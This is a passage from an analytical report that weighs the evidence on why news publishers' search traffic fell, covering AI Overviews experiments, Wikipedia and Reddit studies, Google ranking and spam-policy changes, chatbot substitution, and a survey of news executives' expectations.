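But only 0.34% of searches went through AI Mode in early 2026, according to SparkToro, so even if none of them had produced a click, publishers would have lost well under 1% of their search visits. SparkToro's data excludes Google's phone app, where people may use AI Mode more. DesignRush reports a Similarweb estimate of about 280 million AI Mode visits a month, while Google claims more than a billion monthly users, so outside companies are probably missing much of its use. They would have to be missing nearly all of it for AI Mode to explain much of the fall to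 November 2025.

The click counts that Google added to Search Console in December 2026 are largely inconclusive so far. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, reports Google's claim that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features get a higher click-through rate there than in search overall, but most of the sites Wilson-Beales checked did not. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, likewise reports that the combined click-through rate for ten sites in AI search was less than half their rate in web search.

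Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, found about 250,000 clicks from 165 million appearances across ten sites, a rate of 0.15%. But one site accounted for 92.8% of the appearances. Without it, the rate is about 0.7%. Rates for individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. Google's claim weights small and huge sites equally, so it could be true even if the overall rate is very low.

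A low click-through rate can still bring a useful number of visits if links appear often enough. Southern (2026) reported in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* that a site that withdrew from those features estimated they had supplied 21% of its Google clicks. In Pew's data from March 2025, links inside summaries received just over 1% of all clicks on Google's results. One site is weak evidence, but Google now shows many more summaries than it did then and has put more links in them. The new reports combine AI Overviews with AI Mode, so publishers still can't work out a click-through rate for AI Mode alone.

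## Studies that test whether AI search features cause the losses

Pew and most of the click-through studies compare searches that had a summary with different searches that didn't. To know whether a summary deprived a publisher of a click, one would have to know what the same person would have done on the same page without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers instead use a comparison group of similar people or sites that didn't get the feature, and assume that what happened to this group would have happened to the affected people or sites without it.

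Researchers can get a comparison group in two ways. In a randomised experiment, they choose at random who sees AI Overviews, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Google could do this with millions of users, while outsiders can do it on a small scale with volunteers who install a browser extension that hides the overviews. Researchers can also run a difference-in-differences study, because Google launched overviews in some countries before others. They measure how traffic changed where the feature arrived and subtract the change over the same months where it hadn't. This needs no volunteers and can cover a huge number of visits, but countries differ in many ways besides whether they have overviews.

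### Hiding the overviews at random

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), by two economists of digital platforms, reports the randomised experiment that Radsch described. The economists recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. All used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their desktop browser. A browser extension recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. For 374 people, it also removed every AI overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google's normal page, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

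The two main groups made 70,132 searches, and Google produced an overview for about 42% of them. The table shows the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, including clicks on links inside an overview.

| Type of search | Overviews visible | Overviews hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | −38% |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 | −5%, within chance |
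| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | −19% |

The middle row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups should have clicked about equally often there, and they did. More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so they probably didn't behave differently because they had guessed the study's purpose.

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) puts the loss at 39.8% in a revised analysis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told Seufert that the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks and that people again clicked more when the extension hid the overviews. About 60% of participants still had the extension installed by then.

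The experiment also shows that Google's choice of which searches get an overview explains very little of the gap in clicks, at least for these people in early 2026. Data from Google's normal page alone (0.38 with an overview, 0.63 without) would suggest that overviews reduce clicks by 40%, close to the randomised estimate of 38%. Without overviews, the searches that normally bring one up would have led to nearly as many clicks as other searches (0.61 against 0.66). Pew's 40% therefore looks more believable than it did on its own, although *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click rates as Pew, rightly makes no causal claim from them.

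Law's estimate of a 58% loss for the top-ranked page looks somewhat high. In the experiment, the top result got 0.23 clicks per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.12 when the overview appeared above it, a loss of 48%.

Nearly all of the effect came from the more than 80% of overviews that appeared at the very top of the page, where clicks fell from 0.60 per search to 0.32. Overviews further down made no difference (0.69 against 0.68). Google chooses the position, so this could partly reflect the kind of search, but it is also consistent with people reading whatever comes first.

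Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in time spent on the site or in how often people left immediately. This counts against Reid's argument that overviews mostly remove visits in which someone finds a fact and leaves at once, because the remaining visits would then have been longer on average in the group that saw overviews. They also found that links inside overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks, which is several times the share in Pew's data but far too little to replace the clicks lost to overviews.

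### From clicks per search to total clicks

Publishers would lose less if overviews also made people search more. Agarwal and Sen report no significant change in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. Among the 713 people in the two main groups who stayed for the full two weeks, those who saw overviews averaged 98 searches and those who didn't averaged 93. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 22 fewer searches without overviews to 12 more.

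Google's claim fits easily within that range. Reid said people search over 10% more for the kinds of query that show overviews. If those queries make up 42% of searches, people would search about 4% more overall, or four extra times in two weeks. The experiment's best estimate is five extra searches, but it is too imprecise to distinguish an increase of four from no change.

People who saw overviews still clicked through to outside sites 15% less often, about 51 times in two weeks compared with 60 for those who didn't see them. Counting only the difference on searches that triggered an overview, the loss was 13% of all clicks, with a confidence interval of roughly 7% to 18%. The loss per search was 19%, as the table shows. So overviews reduced these people's clicks to websites by somewhere around 13% to 19%.

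The AI Mode group clicked even less, at 0.36 clicks per search. But many of its members dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get their normal results back, so those who remained probably minded AI Mode least. Agarwal and Sen also counted each AI Mode session as one search, even if it contained several questions. They call the result exploratory. Few people would choose to use AI Mode for every search, including those where they only want to reach a particular website, so the figure is a poor guide to how AI Mode affected publishers in 2025.

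### Wikipedia in different languages

Wikipedia is useful for a difference-in-differences study because it publishes its traffic and has the same articles in many languages. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English articles with their counterparts in languages whose readers mostly didn't have AI Overviews yet. The latest version measures visits from search engines, which is much closer to Chartbeat's measure than clicks per search is.

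The comparison with Japanese covers 315,054 articles that exist in both languages. It ends in July 2024, just before Google launched AI Overviews in Japan.

| Average monthly search visits per article | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 5,836 | 926 |
| May to July 2024 | 4,947 | 941 |
| Change | −15.2% | +1.5% |

A plain before-and-after comparison would blame overviews for the whole 15.2%. The difference-in-differences method instead assumes that, without overviews, English visits would have grown at the same rate as Japanese ones:

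5,836 × 1.0154 ≈ 5,926

The actual number was 4,947, which is 16.5% lower, and that is the estimated effect.

The estimate depends on the assumption, which economists call parallel trends. School calendars give an obvious reason to doubt it here. American schools break up in May or June, while the Japanese school year starts in April and June is an ordinary month of lessons. If the holidays alone had reduced English visits by 10%, the data in the table would be the same, but the expected number would have been about 5,333 instead of 5,926, and the effect of overviews would be only 7%.

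Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore rely on comparisons with German and French articles, and use Japanese only to support the direction of the effect. Google didn't launch overviews in Germany until March 2025 or in France until July 2026, so these comparisons can run from May to December 2024. Each covers roughly half a million articles. Search visits to English articles fell 5.45% relative to German ones (95% confidence interval about 3.3% to 7.6%) and 4.82% relative to French ones (about 2.2% to 7.3%).

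They also checked whether the languages were already drifting apart before the launch. English was not steadily losing ground to the others, and a pretend launch date in March 2024 produced no significant effect. But they had only five months of earlier data, and English did diverge from the other languages in some of those months. The German result stays distinguishable from zero if the gap drifts each month by up to 40% of the largest monthly swing before the launch, and the French result does so for drifts of up to 35%. They consider this robust because it allows for drift in eight consecutive months. The margin is still a bit uncomfortable, since monthly drifts half the size of that swing, all in the same direction, could leave the result compatible with no effect.

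### Why the Wikipedia estimate fell from 15% to 5%

An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, estimated that overviews had reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Other researchers have cited that figure.

That version compared daily page views instead of percentages. English articles went from an average of 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242. Articles in the four comparison languages (Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese) averaged about 153 views and lost 21. Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves 221, which is 15% of 1,458.

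But an article with 153 views a day can't lose 242 of them. In percentages, English fell 16.6% and the comparison languages fell 13.5%, so English did only about 3.6% worse than the others. Most of the 15% was a decline that occurred on Wikipedia in every language. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used absolute numbers because advertising income depends on the number of visits, but that doesn't mean the larger edition would have lost no more views than the smaller ones without overviews. The revision uses a proportional model. It also uses different comparison languages and counts only search visits, so the change of method may not explain the whole difference between the 15% and 5% estimates, but the 5% is clearly the better one.

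The estimate is also an average over all English search visits, including those from countries where Google hadn't launched overviews. If half of the visits came from countries that had them, the loss there would be about 10%, which isn't far below the experiment's 13% to 19%. Overviews were also probably less common in 2024 than in early 2026, so the two designs agree more closely than they appear to from their headline numbers.

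### A study in which overviews helped

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found an effect in the opposite direction, with AI overviews increasing activity on Reddit. Google's rules keep sexually explicit Reddit communities out of overviews but not out of ordinary search results, so the researchers used those communities as a comparison group. Across 105,012 communities, those that overviews could cite had a 12.0% rise in daily comments and a 12.4% rise in the number of people commenting after August 2024, relative to the explicit ones.

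The gains were more than twice as large in communities about opinions and personal experience as in those about facts. Zhang and colleagues think this is because a summary can give readers a fact without a visit to the source, but can only make them aware of a discussion. Earlier research they cite found that overall news reading among Google News users in Spain fell by about a fifth when the service closed there in 2014, so a Google product that shows pieces of other people's work can bring those people readers.

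A community's comments could rise even as its visits fell, because most people who look up a fact on Reddit never comment. The timing also makes the result harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues date the start of overviews to 15 August 2024, when they reached six more countries, but Americans had already had them for three months. Google changed its rankings that month too.

Explicit communities may have been on a different path from the rest of Reddit anyway. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, show how such differences can make a comparison misleading. They compared 26 communities where people ask for information with 90 hobby communities, and found that different types of community were drifting apart before ChatGPT existed. Their largest apparent effect, an 18% fall in posts to communities for idle curiosity, matched a trend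 already under way. They did not directly examine overviews, but drift of that size could produce a 12% gain as easily as a loss.

Reddit's gains in discussions of personal experience largely disappeared after AI Mode launched. If those gains were real, their loss suggests that people stopped visiting the discussions once they could ask follow-up questions on Google. That would fit the timing of the steepest fall in Chartbeat's data, though AI Mode still had very little measured use.

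### What there is on news sites

None of these studies isolates news. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) does study newspapers, but its causal test measures how blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, affects a site's traffic. Many publishers have told these crawlers not to visit their sites. The paper compares 30 newspaper sites that did this at different times or not at all. In the six weeks after a site blocked the crawlers, its weekly visits fell about 7% relative to sites that hadn't, with a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%. After about 20 weeks, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

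The analysis measures total visits rather than search visits, and it stops before May 2024 so that overviews can't affect it. The 7% is therefore not evidence of how many readers newspapers lost to overviews.

Zhao and Berman also chart Semrush's estimates of search visits to the 30 newspapers, which were broadly stable until May 2024 and then fell. That timing suggests AI Overviews caused the decline, but this part of their work has no comparison group. An earlier version quoted by MediaPost also dated the start of the decline in total traffic to after August 2024, when Google changed its rankings. Chartbeat and Similarweb recorded high search traffic later in 2024, after Semrush's estimates had begun to fall. Because the data firms disagree about when the fall began, its timing can't establish the cause.

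### Applying the results to the Chartbeat panel

The experiment measures how many clicks sites lose when search results include AI overviews, compared with results that have none. Estimating American sites' losses since November 2024 therefore requires subtracting the clicks they had already lost by then.

Pew's 18%, from March 2025, is the nearest count of how many real people's searches showed an overview near the start of the period. If each overview removed 38% of clicks, websites were already losing about 7%. The experiment's estimates for early 2026 are 13% to 19%. The fall over the year would then be between:

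1 − 0.87 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 6%

1 − 0.81 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 13%

Semrush's much lower share for January 2025, 6.49%, would raise the upper figure to 17%. American sites in the Chartbeat panel lost 38% of their search referrals, so on these assumptions overviews directly caused between a sixth and a little under half of the fall. The click-through studies gave a similar range, but they used observational estimates of the loss per search, while this calculation uses a randomised one.

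The result could overstate the loss for news sites, because the experiment covers clicks to every kind of website and Google showed few overviews for hard news in 2025. Even in March 2026, NewzDash found them on only 14.40% of national news searches. A 38% loss of clicks on those searches would reduce clicks from all national news searches by about 5%. Google doesn't publish the topics or thresholds that decide when an overview appears, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out, so researchers have to keep testing. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, easily got overviews about the German government in one round of tests and fewer in a later one.

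Other differences are reasons to raise the estimate. The effect was larger for people over 37, and the average participant was 38, which is probably young for a newspaper's audience. The experiment also left out phones, where an overview can fill the screen. This may not matter much, since the *Daily Mail* found similar gaps in click-through rates on phones and desktop computers, but nobody has run the same experiment on phones.

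Germany had no earlier losses to subtract, so German sites could have lost the full 13% to 19% if overviews had become as common there by November 2025 as they were in the experiment. European sites in the Chartbeat panel lost about as much, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the European figure also covers Britain and France, where overviews didn't arrive during the year. Losses within Germany also varied widely by industry, according to estimates by the search-data company SISTRIX that PPC Land reports, so a national average would be a poor guide to losses at news sites.

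A two-week experiment can also miss slow changes in habit. Everyone in it had been using Google with overviews for more than a year. If that had taught them to click less on every search, hiding the overviews for two weeks wouldn't undo the habit, and both groups would click less by the same amount. Sen told Seufert that people could also come to click more, if they learn to scroll past the summaries.

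The experiment also can't detect people who stopped using Google for some questions and asked a chatbot instead, since the lottery didn't affect who used ChatGPT. Padilla and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues summarise, estimated that adopting such tools reduces a person's searches by roughly 20%, and that the resulting losses in browsing are concentrated on smaller websites. Only people who took up chatbots between the two Novembers would add to the one-year fall. If a tenth of searchers did so, total searches would drop by about 2%. That is small next to 33%, but publishers would lose those referrals even if the share of searches that lead to a click stayed the same.

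## Google's ranking changes and other explanations

Newman's discussion of the fall names AI Overviews and AI Mode but no change in how Google ranks pages. The press suggested that rankings played a part. The Guardian's article on the report, reprinted in Ammon News' *Publishers fear AI search summaries and chatbots mean ‘end of traffic era’*, attributed the fall to AI overviews, chatbots and "changes to the search algorithms". It didn't identify those changes or offer evidence that they reduced visits to publishers' sites. MediaPost's *Publishers Fear The 'Traffic Era' Is Over And Blame AI Search Summaries* (2026) summarized the Guardian article without mentioning the algorithms. TechCentral.ie's *AI search results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (2026) kept closer to Newman and called AI's share of the decline uncertain.

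The randomised experiment suggests that AI Overviews directly caused less than half of the fall at American sites, so the Guardian's addition is worth checking. The other possible causes would produce different patterns.

| Possible cause | When search referrals should fall | Where the losses should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Core updates | In steps, around each rollout | Sites that drop in the rankings, while others gain |
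| Penalties for partners' content | From November 2024 | Well-known sites with sponsored or review sections |
| A shift to Discover | As Discover grows | Markets where many people use Android |
| A new page layout | After each change | Searches where the site ranks as high as before |
| Chatbots | Gradually | Small sites and pages that answer questions |
| Weaker demand for news | Soon after the US election | American sites and political news, from every source |

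### Core and spam updates

Google lists its ranking updates on a public status page. Four core updates and two spam updates began between 1 November 2024 and 30 November 2025.

| Update | Began | Took about |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 core update | 11 November 2024 | 24 days |
| December 2024 core update | 12 December 2024 | 6 days |
| December 2024 spam update | 19 December 2024 | 7 days |
| March 2025 core update | 13 March 2025 | 14 days |
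| June 2025 core update | 30 June 2025 | 17 days |
| August 2025 spam update | 26 August 2025 | 27 days |

The next core update began on 11 December 2025, too late to affect the 33%.

A core update changes how Google scores pages, so some links move up the results and others move down. If people search for a phrase 1,000 times, a newspaper ranked first gets 276 visits and one ranked tenth gets 24, at the click-through rates in DMG Media's submission. If an update swaps them, the first newspaper loses 91% of its visits from that phrase, but the two together still get 300.

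Chartbeat's combined total falls only if the clicks go to sites outside its panel. If the tenth result belonged to a forum instead of a newspaper, the same swap would cut the panel's visits from 276 to 24.

There is some reason to think clicks moved this way. Google said with its March 2025 update that it was working to show more content from creators through a series of improvements during the year, according to Website Builder Expert's *All The Google Algorithm Updates Since 2022*. Substack's growth in search visits would fit that. Wikipedia is less likely to have gained clicks, since its human page views fell about 8% in 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

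The updates don't look unusual. Search Engine Land's *Google March 2025 core update rollout is now complete* (2025) called the March update typical. Semrush data reported in Search Engine Land's *Google March 2025 core update had similar volatility to the previous update* show that it moved rankings about as much as the December 2024 update, which had moved them more than November's. These measurements show how far pages moved, but not whether newspapers lost places to other kinds of site.

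The timing of Google's core updates mostly suggests that they were not the main cause. Google completed five between May 2023 and November 2024, and the Chartbeat panel's search referrals rose about 18% over that period. In North America, search's share of page views stayed at 20% or 21% through the first three quarters of 2025, which included the March and June updates. It dropped to 16% in the fourth quarter, when Google announced no core update until 11 December.

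The decline steepened from about the middle of 2025, so the June update could still have caused a loss that Discover traffic hid. But in that case, more of the loss would probably have appeared in the third quarter.

The November 2024 update needs a separate test because Google was rolling it out for the last 20 days of the base month, finishing in early December. If the update had greatly reduced visits to publishers, December 2024 would have been a lower starting point than November, and the fall over the following year would have been smaller. The fall from December was 34%, about the same as from November, so there is no sign of a large loss from the update, even if the December 2025 update inflated the figure a little.

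The August 2025 spam update fits the timing better, as it finished around 22 September, about a week before the quarter in which search's share dropped. But Google uses spam updates against sites that break its rules, and removing those sites from the results should leave more room for newspapers. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2025), the update was worldwide and did not enforce the policy publishers complain about, which covers partners' content.

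Ranking changes are more convincing as an explanation for why some publishers did so much worse than others. *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that CNN lost 61% of its search visits over two years, the steepest fall among the ten biggest American news sites. An AI feature that appears for everyone would probably affect similar newspapers more evenly. Newman's remark that some publishers had lost a lot and others very little also fits a reshuffle. But a reshuffle among publishers wouldn't lower total referrals.

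Publishers could test this with their Search Console data, which shows how often a site's links appear and how high they rank. If a core update caused the losses, both should have dropped. If both held roughly steady while clicks fell, as they did for the insect advice page, the cause lies in the results page or in how readers respond to it.

### Penalties for partners' content

Google introduced its site reputation abuse policy in March 2024 to stop companies from placing pages on a trusted site to take advantage of its ranking. A reviews business, for example, might supply a section of product recommendations to a newspaper and share the revenue. Those pages could rank higher on the newspaper's site than on an unknown one. People in the search industry call this practice parasite SEO (search engine optimisation).

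On 19 November 2024 Google tightened the policy. Some publishers had argued that they supervised the partner's work or owned part of the business, but Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) said that no amount of involvement by the host would excuse content meant to exploit the host's ranking. Freelance articles and properly marked affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission on sales, don't break the rule by themselves. Google has a lot of discretion in deciding whether a publisher is using outside material to take advantage of the site's reputation.

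A human reviewer enforces the policy through a manual action, a penalty that lowers the offending section in search results or removes it. Google notifies the site's owner in Search Console, and the owner can ask for another review. Moving the section to a different part of the same site doesn't lift the penalty.

Google also has automatic systems that treat a section of a site as a separate site if it is very different from the rest. Such a section can lose the benefit of the newspaper's reputation without breaking any rule. Google doesn't regard this as a demotion, but the publisher still loses visits.

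Google's spam policy affects ordinary sources of income for news organisations, including sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). According to The Current, the German media company ActMeraki complained in April 2025 that the policy was hurting its revenue. European publishers' groups raised similar concerns.

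The European Commission announced an inquiry into Google on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. The Commission's monitoring had indicated that Google was demoting news sites that carried commercial partners' content (Law Society of Ireland, *EU to probe Google policy on news outlets*, 2025). The law requires these platforms to treat publishers in a fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory way (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*, 2025). The Commission asked media outlets for evidence of lost traffic and revenue (SBC News, 2025). Google called the inquiry misguided and without merit.

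Google gave way in part the following summer. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that from 30 August manual actions would no longer affect the results shown to people in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google may still rank the section separately from the rest of the site there. The Commission welcomed the change and said it would keep monitoring Google, according to InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026). (The Commission did fine Google €460 million in July 2026 over its search results, but for favouring its own services, which is a different case.)

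The policy began at the right time to explain the 33% fall, but little else about it fits. A manual action affects only the section with the partner's content, so penalties alone could have caused the fall only if those sections had supplied a third of search referrals across the 2,576 sites. If they supplied 5% and Google removed them all, total referrals would fall by 5%. Even that seems high, since most publishers presumably received no penalty.

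Small publishers lost far more of their search traffic than large ones, which also counts against the policy as an explanation. Partners pay for a place on sites with strong reputations, so the policy should have hurt large, famous publishers most. It may still have cost individual companies a lot of money, because visitors to product reviews are often about to buy something and bring in more money than most news readers.

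The European change could provide a further test. If penalties had been holding publishers back, their visits from European searchers should recover after 30 August 2026, while those from American searchers should not. Chartbeat's third-quarter figures show search's share well below the previous year's in both Northern and Southern Europe, but they include only one month of the new arrangement. The fourth-quarter figures will be more informative, although the automatic separation could prevent a recovery even where a penalty had caused the original loss.

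### Discover and the results page

Google announced no update specifically for Discover during the year of the one-third fall. The first such update on its status page began on 5 February 2026. It applied to English-language users in the United States, and Google said it would look at expanding it later, according to Tame the Bots, which copies Google's status feed. The update took almost 22 days, longer than the two weeks Google had allowed.

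A change to Discover wouldn't directly alter the 33% fall in search referrals, because Chartbeat counts Discover visits separately. Discover referrals also fell, by 21%. If readers had searched less because Discover already gave them the news they wanted, those referrals should have risen, especially in countries where, as the Reuters Institute notes, many people use Android and Discover matters more.

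Google changed its results page during the year. Besides AI Mode, it tried spoken summaries called Audio Overviews and a voice search called Search Live, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Extra material on the page, whether or not it comes from AI, can reduce clicks even for a newspaper that keeps its ranking.

Law's comparison of search terms supports this explanation, since click-through rates roughly halved over two years on terms that never had an overview. UCLA Anderson Review cites a Seer Interactive finding that click-through rates on searches without an overview fell 41% in a year, for unclear reasons. That is hard to reconcile with the rise Seer found on informational searches without overviews, though the set of such searches keeps changing.

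The randomised experiment can't measure the effect of other layout changes because both of its main groups saw the same page apart from the overview. Any other box that took clicks from publishers would have done so in both groups. Layout changes could therefore add to the estimated effect of overviews, but no published test isolates their effect on news sites.

Semrush data may help explain the drop in late 2025. Among search terms that had an overview, the share that were navigational, meaning the person wanted a particular site, rose from 0.84% in January to 10.33% in October, according to UCLA Anderson Review. If Google had begun summarising the news for people who typed a newspaper's name, it would have put some of publishers' most reliable clicks at risk. But the same article gives another count in which only 0.1% were navigational, so the trend needs checking.

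### Questions that go to chatbots

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when the Reuters Institute published its report, but supplied only 0.02% of publishers' referrals. That is consistent with the report's other figures, since search's 7.3% divided by 500 is about 0.015%.

Chartbeat later found that page views from ChatGPT had risen by more than 200% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios, but all chatbots together still accounted for less than 1% of page views. If ChatGPT's referrals tripled over the same year as the one-third fall, publishers gained about one visit from ChatGPT for every 370 they lost from Google search.

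This shows that chatbots don't replace the lost visits, but it is little help in estimating how many of those visits publishers lost because of chatbots, since Chartbeat records a referral only when someone clicks a link. Suppose people ask ChatGPT 100 questions that they would once have typed into Google, and that those searches would have led to 40 visits to publishers. If people click only one link across all those answers, publishers lose 40 visits from Google and gain one from ChatGPT. Fewer people need the source when the answer is better. Newman describes the links in ChatGPT as a small citations button for those who wish to dig deeper.

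To measure how much chatbots replace search, Padilla and colleagues tracked how people's searches changed after they started using a chatbot. They used desktop browsing records from a panel of over a million Americans in 2022 and 2023. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they found 2,041 people who began using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Bard at least once a week for three weeks in a row. They compared people who started earlier with those who started later.

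For about 20 weeks, the new users searched as much as before. Then their searches fell, eventually to 21.7% below the earlier average. Searches with words such as "how" and "why" dropped sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady. The researchers think people needed a few months to learn which questions a chatbot could answer well.

Visits to the 500 biggest websites did not decline significantly, but visits to the smallest sites, which together made up a quarter of web traffic, fell 41.8%. Chartbeat's figures also show larger losses at smaller sites. A shift of questions to chatbots also fits the heavier losses on lifestyle and utility pages. Axios reports that sites offering content such as health advice or gardening tips get more chatbot visits per article than news sites do, which suggests that people ask chatbots about those subjects.

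A shift from searching to chatbots would explain only part of the one-third fall. Even if every searcher had taken up a chatbot between the two Novembers and searched 21.7% less, referrals would have fallen by only about 22%, assuming the remaining searches produced clicks at the old rate. If a fifth of searchers had done so, the fall would have been about 4%. The loss would be larger for publishers that depend on how-to questions and smaller for a newspaper whose readers type its name into Google.

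Timing reduces the estimate further, because with a 20-week delay, someone who started using ChatGPT in August 2025 would not yet have changed their searches by November. The 21.7% could be too high or too low for 2025, since the delay may be shorter with today's more accurate chatbots and the early users Padilla and colleagues studied were not typical of the public.

Gradual adoption also doesn't easily explain a drop as sudden as the one in late 2025. Google says people are searching more than ever, which makes a collapse in searching an unlikely cause of the 33% fall. Substitution is still possible, since new kinds of search could outnumber the questions people now take elsewhere.

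Google's AI features were not available in France during the year, but people there could use ChatGPT, and Google's core updates applied. A monthly Chartbeat series for French sites would therefore show how much search traffic publishers lost for reasons other than Google's AI features.

### Weaker demand for news

If people lose interest in the news, they search for it less, visit newspapers' homepages less and open fewer links from friends. Referrals from every source should then fall at about the same time. In Flynn and Fischer's chart, total visits to leading American news sites peak in November 2024, as this explanation would predict.

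In *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) goes further and argues that AI is not the root cause. Direct visits and branded traffic, which includes searches for a publisher by name, had been falling for some time, and Clarkson-Bennett partly blames audiences. When fewer people search for a newspaper by name, it loses Google referrals even if Google changes nothing.

But a decline in branded searches should hurt famous publishers more than small ones, and the small ones lost more.

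The Guardian reported, in an article reprinted by Ammon News, that lifestyle, celebrity and travel content suffered much more than current affairs. This also counts against the election explanation, because political coverage ought to lose the most readers after an election. The pattern looks more like the effect of AI summaries or chatbots.

Still, weaker demand could account for a large part of the American fall. Chartbeat's American sites lost 28% of their referrals from all sources and 38% of those from search. If demand alone had reduced search referrals by 28%, the additional loss specific to search would be:

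1 − 0.62 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 14%

The experiment suggests that AI Overviews reduced search referrals to these sites by 6% to 13% over the year, so very little would be left for ranking changes or chatbots to explain. In Europe, search referrals fell slightly less than referrals as a whole, so the same calculation leaves no search-specific decline to explain.

The result is quite different if one uses Chartbeat's yearly averages, in which total page views across the network fell by only 6%:

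1 − 0.62 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 34%

Subtracting 13% for AI Overviews and 4% for chatbots leaves a loss of about 21%, which would have to come from ranking changes, a new layout or some cause that nobody has measured.

The 28% fall is the better comparison for the 38% fall because it comes from the same sites in the same two months, and the election raised the starting point for both. But it is probably larger than the fall in demand, because it includes the search losses themselves. Some of the decline in other traffic may also be a delayed result of the decline in search, since a reader who never discovers a newspaper through Google is less likely to visit its homepage later.

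Lower demand for news is a much weaker explanation for the 40% fall in the year to July 2026, because direct, internal and dark social traffic grew, according to Southern. Readers who had lost interest in the news would not have visited more often by those routes.

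## The survey behind the 43% expectation

The 43% figure is the average of 268 guesses by people who run news organisations. It doesn't come from traffic data, so it doesn't depend on which explanation of the one-third fall is right.

The survey ran from 18 November to 20 December 2025 and was open only to people the Reuters Institute had invited. The 280 respondents came from 51 countries and territories, though most worked in Europe or the United States. Tobitt counts 64 editors-in-chief, 64 chief executives or managing directors, and 51 heads of digital or innovation among them. The Reuters Institute calls them a "strategic sample", meaning it picked people for the jobs they hold, and doesn't present them as representative of the industry.

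Newman's other accounts of the survey give different numbers of respondents. *Publishers focus on distinctiveness and trust* (Newman, 2026) gives more than 260, probably because some people skipped questions. The transcript of *What should we expect from journalism in 2026?* (Reuters Institute, 2026), a podcast about the report, gives 218, almost certainly a mistake for 280.

The mix of respondents' employers probably changed little from the year before. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2025* (2025) reports that 54% of that year's participants came from organisations with a background in print, 25% from broadcasters and 18% from publishers that started online. Small websites that depend on how-to articles seem to have lost the most search traffic, but they probably employed few of the respondents behind the 43% expectation.

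### The question and the answers

Newman asked how "traffic from search engines might have changed in three years time". People answered on a slider from −100% (no search traffic) to +100% (twice as much). Twelve of the 280 did not answer.

The question didn't specify whose traffic. Newman treats the answers as predictions about each respondent's own company, which is the natural reading, but an editor who expects rivals to lose more traffic would predict a larger fall if they took the question to be about the whole industry.

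Discover is a bigger ambiguity because some executives may well have counted it as search traffic. In the Chartbeat data, search and Discover together send nearly three times as many referrals as search alone, so two executives who set the slider to the same figure could have meant very different amounts of traffic.

The answers ranged from a few people who expected to lose less than 20% of their search traffic to around a fifth who expected to lose more than 75%. On the Reuters Institute podcast, Newman described "a lot of pessimists" who expected to lose most of their traffic, and others who expected smaller effects because they already had strong relationships with readers. The more hopeful publishers may have been thinking of their whole audience rather than just search traffic, since readers who go straight to a newspaper's homepage don't affect how many others arrive from Google.

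The gloomiest fifth pulled the average down a long way. If exactly a fifth of participants expected losses of between 75% and 100%, they contributed 15 to 20 points of the 43. The other four-fifths must then have expected an average loss of between 29% and 35%:

(43 − 20) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 29

(43 − 15) ÷ 0.8 = 35

So most of the people surveyed may have had something closer to a third in mind.

The average is also unweighted, so each person's answer counts the same however many readers their company has. Suppose a newspaper with 10 million search visits a month expects to lose 20% of them, and a local site with 100,000 expects to lose 80%. The average expectation is a 50% loss. But if both are right, together they lose about 2.1 million of their 10.1 million visits, or 21%.

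The 43% is therefore the average fall that executives expect, and it may be a poor forecast of the fall in search traffic to publishers as a whole. If small publishers expect bigger losses than large ones, which would be reasonable because they have lost more so far, an average weighted by traffic would show a smaller fall.

The figure is also less precise than it looks. If the answers typically differed from the average by about 30 points, surveying a different 268 people from the same pool could easily have given a result three or four points higher or lower. The "more than 40%" in Newman's summary is a better description than 43%, and much better than the "almost halve" later in the report.

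### Search traffic and all traffic

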